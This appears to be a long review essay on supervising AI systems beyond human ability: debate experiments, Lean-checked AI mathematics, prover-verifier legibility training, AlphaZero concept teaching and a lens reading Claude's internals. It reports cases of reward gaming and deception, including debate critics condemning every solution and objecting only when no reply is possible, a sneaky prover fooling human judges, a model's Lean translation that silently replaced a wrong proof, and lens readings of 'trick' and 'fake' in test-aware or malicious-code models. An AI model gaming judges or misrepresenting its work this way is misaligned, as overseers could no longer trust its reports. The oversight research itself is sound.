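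A smaller training experiment from the same summer, which Kenton and colleagues also discuss, used the open model Qwen3-30B on easier competition problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Training with debate produced more accurate solutions than training on the judge's verdicts alone, but less accurate ones than training on the right answers. During debate training, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In longer debates, the critic would first agree that a solution looked right, then condemn it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The reported comparison comes from one run of each method. Kenton and colleagues say the model could already solve most of the problems, which they think is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens.

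Neither training study had the debaters split claims into subclaims. Guan and Hou's study did, but its models were so small and learned so little that the result is almost no evidence about recursion with capable models.

### True statements that steer the judge

A judge can reach the right verdict and still form a biased view of the subject. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that a debater often has many true arguments that would win, and can choose which to present, in what order, and how to frame them. For example, a debater could prove that a bridge is unsafe using evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge may believe this suggestion even though the debate never tests it, because the question was only whether the bridge is unsafe.

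A mathematical example shows how a correct answer can carry an extra message. A list has two halves, and the task is to find any marked entry. Depending on a hidden fact, either a quarter or three quarters of the marked entries are in the second half. If a program tries entries at random until it finds a marked one, its answer is always correct, but the half the entry comes from is a clue to the hidden fact. A program that knows the fact can strengthen the clue by searching one half more often, and its answer will still always be correct.

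Holland and colleagues prove a similar result for the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports probabilities. She can shift each report by an amount too small for Bob to challenge, with almost no effect on her chance of winning. The amount of information leaked grows with the number of rounds and the square of the shift, so a shift half as large needs about four times as many rounds to reveal the same amount. As a partial remedy, they let Bob challenge Alice's average error over many rounds. Averaging over 100 rounds lets him detect shifts about a tenth as large, but the judge must do more work.

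The theorems are about revealing a hidden fact to whoever reads the debate, not about making the reader believe something false. The paper argues only informally about framing and includes no experiment. But the concern is reasonable, since accurate quotations did mislead Ought's judges about the activists. It is especially relevant to the claim that checking steps brings understanding, because a person could correctly approve every statement about the bridge and still be wrong about why it is unsafe.

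### People judging unfamiliar science

The judges in the 2026 experiments on code, logic and mathematics were all language models. Studies with human judges have mostly used questions about facts.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested several ways of helping people judge a model's answers in fields they were unlikely to know. None did better overall than letting people consult the model. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on claims about COVID-19, using judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views.

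Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people online. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and chose again. The statements were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life and supersonic passenger aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate, with three turns of up to 100 words per side.

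Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who read a debate, or from 38 to 53 people out of 92. It fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among those with a single adviser. About half of each group began with a false belief about the topic, but the debate group's accuracy still started about ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The final figures differ by about nine points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size.

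Combining several people's judgements improved accuracy, which rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when groups voted after the debate and gave confident members more weight. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not raise accuracy further.

When models judged the same debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Gemma's result fits the finding that judges need a minimum level of ability, although this test was of facts rather than reasoning.

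The human judges were outside their expertise, but the questions didn't require reasoning they would struggle to follow. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. A person who doesn't know can understand both answers and could look up the right one. The physics debates of 2019 and 2020 were harder to judge because the judges had to follow arguments built on concepts they found confusing. The question about supersymmetry would be harder still for a layperson, who would need someone to explain the answer before they could look anything up.

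## Mathematical proofs that can be checked without being understood

In 2018, Irving and colleagues had considered whether a judge could do without such an explanation. They imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says that the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know most of the words in either, so the debate continues until it reaches one small inference:

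1. Any free functor from sets to groups is left adjoint to a forgetful functor.
2. There is only one forgetful functor.
3. No functor has more than one left adjoint.
4. So there is only one free functor from sets to groups.

The debaters agree on the first three statements, and Alice says the fourth is false. A judge who knows nothing about functors can still see that she is wrong, because the argument has the same form as "The heir is the eldest child of the mayor, there is only one mayor, and nobody has two eldest children, so there is only one heir." Alice can't then dispute the third statement, because she has already said that the first mistake is in the fourth.

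Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy about whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't know, and whether a debater could slip in a flaw that looked like logic. Their example shows how that might happen. When mathematicians say that a functor has only one left adjoint, they mean that any two are interchangeable for almost every purpose, not that there is literally only one. There are also many forgetful functors, so the second statement is true only if both debaters have a particular one in mind. A dishonest debater could later use the fourth statement in the literal sense, and the judge would have no way to notice, so the honest debater would have to catch it, as with the two meanings of "the iceberg" in the physics debates.

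A long debate is also hard to follow, even if every step is easy. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate of 100 statements and a judge who can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory the judge can still reach the right verdict, just as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the score at the end. But they thought real people might make more mistakes judging this way.

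The judge can check the proof without understanding functors because mathematicians have specified exactly what anyone may infer from the word. Much human reasoning uses concepts that nobody has defined this precisely. A doctor may rightly think that a patient looks seriously ill but be unable to write rules that would let a stranger check that judgment. Irving and colleagues listed such concepts among the reasons why honesty might not be the best strategy in a debate. They added that some good arguments may depend on methods of reasoning that people don't know yet. A debater who used probability would first have to convince a judge who had never encountered it that its rules are sound, and might fail.

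### What a proof assistant checks

In mathematics, a computer can do the judge's job for every step. A proof assistant is a program that checks definitions, theorems and proofs written in a formal language. Lean, a widely used one, began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for verifying software. Its kernel, a small part of the code, checks only the form of the argument, like the judge in the example, and accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules.

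Lean's kernel can deal with obfuscated arguments, if somebody can write them in Lean. It would go through all 1,048,576 steps of Alice's formal-logic argument and reject the false one. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that the kernel is a strictly logical program, unlike the statistical models whose proofs it checks. That matters for supervision, because a model that has learned to persuade people has no similar way to get a false proof past the kernel.

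Anyone who relies on a formal proof can leave checking its steps to the computer, but still has to understand the theorem and its definitions to judge whether they mean what was intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly defined "prime" as "odd", Lean would accept a very short proof, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Some of Lean's own conventions can also surprise a reader, such as defining 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers.

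Mathematicians had a reason to want proof assistants long before AI systems wrote proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that equal balls cannot be packed more densely than greengrocers stack oranges. The proof came with about three gigabytes of computer programs and data. After four years, a panel of twelve referees was 99 per cent certain that it was correct, but could not certify all the calculations. Hales and a large team then rewrote the whole proof in a form that proof assistants could check, and finished in 2014.

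Philosophers had already argued about whether a proof gives knowledge if nobody can read through and check it all. Thomas Tymoczko, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), said that it gives the kind of knowledge an experiment does, because the reader has to trust that a machine worked properly. One reply is that mathematicians have always relied on long proofs they haven't read, by colleagues who also make mistakes. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, takes a view close to Tymoczko's in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he doesn't know they are true until he has studied them himself.

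An appeal to authority is good enough for supervising an AI system if the authority is reliable and independent of that system. A proof assistant meets both conditions better than any human expert, but a supervisor who relies on it learns only that the theorem is true.

### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a model that was not yet public. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results that it produced.

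Three of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts were withdrawn within two days. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalised the main results of 300 of the remaining 719, or about 42 per cent. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a single sign error caused all three withdrawals. It invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI says its audit found the mistake, and it also revised 14 other manuscripts, correcting proofs, hypotheses and theorems.

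These 17 manuscripts are only about 2 per cent of the total, but their errors were found in the first few days, before anybody could have read most of the papers closely. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he thinks some of the proofs that Lean hasn't verified contain errors that may be serious. The sign error shows how fragile an argument can be. One wrong step brought down three papers, and a judge who sampled a few steps from each would probably have missed it.

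Even when a result has been formalised, someone needs to check that the formal theorem states the intended result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed this for the 42 per cent. Checking a few hundred theorems and their definitions is much less work than checking hundreds of proofs, but it needs people who know each field.

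The written paper and the formal proof can also differ. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a smaller release in August, the model found the arguments, people used it to write them up, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. If the model mistranslates an argument, Lean may still accept the result.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a simple example. The theorem is that

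$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1$$

GPT-6 Astra was given a wrong proof, which factorises the left-hand side as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. When asked to put the argument into Lean, the model returned a proof that Lean accepted, but this proof used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original proof was sound.

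They found similar differences in the proof that OpenAI had announced in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Its conclusion is that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. At one point, the paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest results in the Lean code need *m* + 5. Elsewhere, the paper and the code differ in both an estimate and the argument for it.

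Bastounis and his co-authors don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. So the theorem is probably true, but Lean hasn't checked the paper's argument, which mathematicians study to find out why the theorem is true.

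Many of the October manuscripts are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Opinions on the writing differ, and Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, noticed that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. OpenAI also had people edit one of the most prominent papers, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it more readable, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

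### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero. If true, it limits how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from the best-known estimate. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. People could verify the proof but could not read it, because at ten seconds a line, it would take one person about 47,000 hours, or more than 20 working years.

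The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
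- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Two of the checkers come with their own formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound.

This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the October manuscripts, mainly because of the first and third checks. The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, using definitions that many people had examined before anyone had a proof. The definitions behind a newer or more specialised question won't have been examined as widely.

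Alpöge wrote that he was publishing the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. By 22 November, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had posted a draft explaining the methods to other mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a computer check alone isn't enough to win the prize.

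A result can be useful to people who don't understand its proof. In one of its October manuscripts, OpenAI claimed to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The result let the number theorist Dongryul Kim avoid several technical complications in his own work. But the proof was still unchecked in late November, and Kim said he didn't know whether anybody understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). His supervisor, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London, said in the same report that mathematicians need to know why something is true as well as what is true.

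In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's papers could use them for many other things. People who know only that the theorems are true can use the theorems, but would have to ask an AI system where else the ideas apply. Similarly, a person who trusts an AI system's advice on any subject without understanding it can follow the advice, but may not notice when circumstances have changed and it no longer applies.

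### Training models to write solutions people can check

Researchers had been trying since at least 2022 to make models' mathematics easier for people to judge. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people read a model's solutions to competition problems and label each step as good, bad or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The labellers marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, about eleven per solution.

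The researchers trained a second model to predict these labels, then used it to choose the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 new problems. The chosen solution had the right answer 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent when the choice was made by a model trained only on whether final answers were right. Taking the most common answer gave 69.6 per cent.

Judging steps also helps reduce the number of solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind reduced the share of correct answers with a mistake in the reasoning to 3.4 per cent, from 14 per cent in the best earlier system. Rewarding only final answers produced about as many right answers, but was not enough to get the reasoning right.

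This is the most successful use of human-checkable steps described so far, but the conditions were favourable. The labellers saw the problem and all the earlier steps, whereas Ought's judges saw one step by itself. The model had already divided each solution into steps, and the labellers understood the mathematics.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model to write more clearly instead. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), they used word problems from primary-school mathematics and three kinds of model:

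- The verifier, a smaller model, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
- The helpful prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing.
- The sneaky prover earned rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier found convincing.

In each round, the verifier trained on solutions by both provers, and then the provers trained against the improved verifier. The sneaky prover's role was much like the dishonest debater's, except that it wrote complete solutions and never replied to anyone.

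When the researchers trained a model without this game, rewarding only right answers, its solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. With the game, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, although the researchers hadn't trained the prover on human judgements. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites this as evidence that training against a weaker verifier can help human readers too.

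The method made honest solutions easier to check, but the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained just for right answers. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax. People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, which shows that a model can learn to write false solutions that fool people more often.

Two features of the experiment make it hard to extend to questions that people can't answer. The training used known answers to teach the verifier and to decide which prover to reward. And the people who judged the solutions could have solved the problems themselves, given more time. A time limit is only a rough substitute for a gap in ability, because more time will let a slow reader follow a clear solution but may not help someone who lacks the concepts.

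Later work suggests that making a model's reasoning easier to read does lower its performance, though by varying amounts. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a model trained with rewards for right answers. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. Adding a reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance slightly. DeepSeek had also tried scoring individual steps, but gave up because steps were hard to define, their correctness was hard to judge, and the model could easily exploit the scoring system. Human labellers would face the first two difficulties as well.

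### Questions without formal rules

People can sometimes check a calculation that they don't have time to do themselves. Suppose an AI system multiplies two tables of numbers, each with 100 rows and 100 columns. The usual method takes a million multiplications, but checking the answer once with a method called Freivalds' check takes about 30,000 operations. The checker picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by the second table and then by the first, and compares the result with the claimed answer multiplied by the same column. If the claimed answer is wrong, the two results agree at most half the time. After five checks, each with a new random column, a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of getting through.

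*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives conditions under which a person can rely on small checks like these, even if the person sometimes makes mistakes. As with Ought's argument trees, adding checks stops more false claims but also wrongly rejects more true ones. In one example, five small checks meet the paper's standard for both kinds of error, while doing the whole multiplication at once with the same effort does not. The figures for how hard people find each task are assumptions, and no people took part.

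The guarantee depends on knowing how often a single check would let a false claim through. The paper assumes this rate is known, so it must be justified separately for each application. For a product of two tables, it can be derived mathematically. If a conference schedule violates any of its 200 requirements, checking one requirement at random has at least a 1 in 200 chance of finding a violation. Nobody knows the rate for questions such as which transit system a city should build or whether an AI tutor is trying to deceive its user. A false claim about these might fail every check or pass them all, depending on what the person checking thinks to ask.

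Putting such questions into Lean would move the difficulty into the definitions. A proof that a plan is safe would need a formal definition of harm, and a mistake in that definition could be as serious as defining "prime" as "odd". For the Riemann Hypothesis, people had to check only a few lines, and number theorists already agreed on what those lines should say. People disagree about what counts as harm, and even those who agree would find it hard to write down every case.

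Translating text into a formal language is a problem even within mathematics. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no computer program can do it faithfully for every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result concerns the worst case, so we can infer little from it about how often ordinary papers would be hard to translate. An argument about a transit system has many more ambiguous words than a mathematical text, and no library like Mathlib defines them.

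Mathematics is unusually easy to train models on, because a developer can reward a model whenever Lean accepts its proof of a given theorem. Sounding convincing gains the model almost nothing. By contrast, in the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, where the judge was a language model, both debaters learned tricks that worked on the judge. A model's improvement at mathematics is therefore weak evidence that it will give sound answers on subjects where a fallible judge decides the reward.

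Formal proofs can help with parts of an ordinary question, such as whether software meets its specification or a timetable has no clashes. Someone then has to judge how well the formal part fits the real situation. For instance, the Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, although water is made of molecules. Lean can check a proof that a solution to the equations breaks down, but engineers need experiments to find out how well the equations describe the water in a pipe.

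## Teaching grandmasters chess ideas found inside a machine

The experts in the physics debates could name the concepts their judges lacked, even when they couldn't explain them briefly, but a machine may use concepts that nobody has named. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person, but it can't explain its moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the program for ideas that people don't have and tried to teach them to four of the best players in the world.

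AlphaZero shares many ideas with people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) predicted many human chess concepts from the program's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. But the overlap may be partial. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy from its deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. Either the deeper layers use ideas that don't match human ones, or they store the same ideas in a form that is harder to read.

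### Finding an idea without knowing what it is

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates which moves are promising and who is winning, and the search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. For each position, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called its activations, and layer 19 produces 16,384 of them.

Schut and colleagues assume that a concept is a direction in this space of numbers. A direction is a list of weights, one per activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

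To find the weights without knowing what the concept is, the researchers compare the continuation that AlphaZero's search rates highest with one that it rates lower. Write *z⁺ₜ* and *z⁻ₜ* for the activations after *t* moves of the better and the worse continuation. The weights *v* are the solution to

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t$$

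The quantity to minimise is the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero and so favours a simple concept. (A list of zeros would also satisfy these conditions, so a working version needs something extra, such as a minimum gap between the two scores.)

Suppose a layer had only three activations, and they stayed near 2, 5 and 1 in the better continuation and 2, 1 and 3 in the worse one. The weights 0, 1 and 0 give scores of 5 and 1, so the second activation alone is enough to tell the continuations apart. With thousands of activations, many directions would separate the two continuations by chance. The researchers therefore add more worse continuations, some of which branch off a move or two later. They also run the comparison in reverse to find things a good plan avoids, such as losing a piece.

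The researchers wanted advanced ideas, so they looked for positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, which means it would score about 61 per cent against the weaker one.

### Discarding most of the candidates

Many directions found this way fit only the position they came from, so Schut and colleagues discarded any concept they could not teach to another network.

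The researchers first collected example positions in which the same weights separate AlphaZero's chosen continuation from a worse one at every move. Each student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of these positions. The researchers trained it to imitate the finished program's choices on a random part of the examples, then tested it on the rest. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, students played such positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of training by self-play.

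Other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved much less. Students trained on a concept's examples did better even on random test positions, so the examples must have taught them something about chess in general as well as the concept.

The researchers next filtered the concepts for novelty. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 and the human games 7,857. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions in each set of games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. Passing this test shows that a concept is unusual in grandmasters' games, though some grandmasters may have considered and rejected it.

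The teaching test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, so about 175 of every 10,000 candidates would survive both. Many of the discarded candidates were probably noise or ideas with no use beyond one position, so these figures don't show that most of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable. But the grandmasters saw only ideas that a network had learned from examples, so we can't tell from their results how much of what AlphaZero knows people could learn.

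### Before and after

The four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, rank in the top 0.004 per cent of internationally rated players. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. They then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An earlier account of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that the players worked at home, with two hours for each set of puzzles and one hour for studying the answers.

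Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying (new puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

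All four grandmasters improved. Of the 13 concepts, players did better on eight after studying, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That error looks too small, because scores change by whole puzzles, and eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles can't have a standard error much below 0.3. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero. It is still probably not luck, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported standard error suggests.

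Even if the improvement is real, the players may have learned only to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves, rather than the concepts themselves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that players at this level already look for such moves. I don't find this fully convincing, because the researchers had picked positions where the best move was hard to find, and anyone who sees a dozen such answers in a row will learn to distrust the obvious move.

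A control group of other grandmasters who spent the hour on AlphaZero's moves in random positions could have settled this. The researchers used this kind of control for the student networks, but they describe none for the players. World champions are hard to recruit, so an easier check would have been to include some new puzzles from concepts the player hadn't studied. Equal gains on those puzzles would have meant that the players had learned something general about AlphaZero's style.

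Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and that seems fair.

### Learning from examples

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive the bishop away, and the bishop then goes to e3. The apparently wasted move has drawn the pawn forward, which weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen (nine points in the usual count) for a knight and a bishop (six points together) and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

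A grandmaster can check this explanation by playing through the moves and judging the final position. The explanation works like a short argument tree, except that most people couldn't judge the last step. A casual player would see that White no longer has a queen and conclude that the plan was a blunder.

The explanation covers only one position, but the concept is what all the positions in its group have in common. In another puzzle from the group, White makes a quiet queen move and later offers the pawn in front of the king. The researchers summarize the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term and defensive goals, often by improving where the pieces stand. That description would fit much of good chess. The researchers admit that it may not be clear exactly what unites the examples and that their descriptions may miss some of the concept's depth.

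The researchers also drew a graph linking the concept to ones that already have names. It connects the concept to how much space White controls and to recapturing pieces, which wouldn't help anyone find the bishop's detour either. These descriptions simplify the concept and leave out the part a player needs. The examples seem to preserve more of it, since the grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the next four, though nobody can say exactly what that player learned.

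Schut and colleagues gave the players no explanations in words, so that a bad description couldn't spoil the test. The study therefore doesn't show that examples teach better than words. Chess players are also used to learning from puzzles. The researchers chose top players because they suspected that only people at the limit of human knowledge could pick up these ideas, and they expect that others might need a different kind of teaching.

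The grandmasters' answers were scored against AlphaZero's own moves. This is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero's wins show that it plays well, but an AI system's advice on a city's transit system has no such record behind it. A supervisor who studied that advice until they could predict the next recommendation might have gained real insight, or might have learned to make the same mistakes as the system.

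### Words that a language model doesn't say

Language models, unlike AlphaZero, already connect their internal activity to words, which gives researchers another way to study that activity. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used this connection in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to read some of what happens inside Claude, mainly Sonnet 4.5, before it answers.

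Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the list of numbers that the model holds at each word and updates from layer to layer. The researchers calculate how a small change to these numbers would change the model's final layer, at that word and at later ones, and average the result over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

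Here *h* is the numbers, *ℓ* is the layer, and *t* and *t′* are places in the text. Multiplying the current numbers by *J* and converting the result into words gives a ranked list of words this activity would tend to make the model say, whether or not the model says them now.

In one test, the model had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the sentence, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word was in the text. A person can easily check these two steps. They also come from the model's processing, whereas a written chain of thought may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

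The researchers checked that such words affect what the model reports. They asked it to think of a sport, and the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model reported rugby instead. Across many trials in different categories, swaps like this put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

The researchers then split the model's representation of each concept into a part that the lens can express as a combination of 16 words, and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the representation's variation, but swapping it still worked 59 per cent of the time. Swapping the remainder worked only 5 per cent of the time, and that effect disappeared when they stopped the remainder from changing the part the lens can read.

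The lens therefore reaches a small share of the model's activity, but one that matters a great deal for what the model can report. This share never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activity. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but had trouble with more complex reasoning. The amount of variation is a poor guide to importance, and a good part of the remaining activity handles routine matters such as grammar, so the lens does not necessarily miss nine tenths of the model's reasoning.

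The lens misses some information that affects the answer. When the model continued a passage set in the past, it used the right tense, but the word "past" didn't appear in the lens. The word appeared only when the model was asked when the events took place. A word's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using that information. The readings are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they show only the next word of the output. The basic method finds only concepts that the model can write as a single token.

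The readings can still give useful warnings. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests it showed "fake", a sign that the model had identified the situation as a test. People have to interpret these words, and the researchers who saw "trick" already knew what that model had learned to do. Without that knowledge, "fake" could mean that the model has identified the test as staged or that it is about to forge a document.

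Hiding a thought from the lens may be difficult, at least for the models in these tests. When they were told to ignore a topic, it appeared in the lens less often than when they were told to think about it, but more often than when nobody had mentioned it. None of the tested models had a reason to hide anything.

The work has had some outside scrutiny. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the team was still changing its report while they discussed it, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

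The lens would help only a little with ideas like the one behind the bishop's detour, because it describes everything in words the model already has. If a concept has no word, the lens could at best list related words, such as "space" or "sacrifice", which would be as vague as the researchers' own descriptions. The method that Schut and colleagues used on AlphaZero doesn't start from words, and they suggest that it could work on other systems, though they haven't tried. But it relied on AlphaZero's search to identify the better continuation. To apply it to a language model's advice on economic policy, people would first have to judge which answers were better, which is what they need help with.
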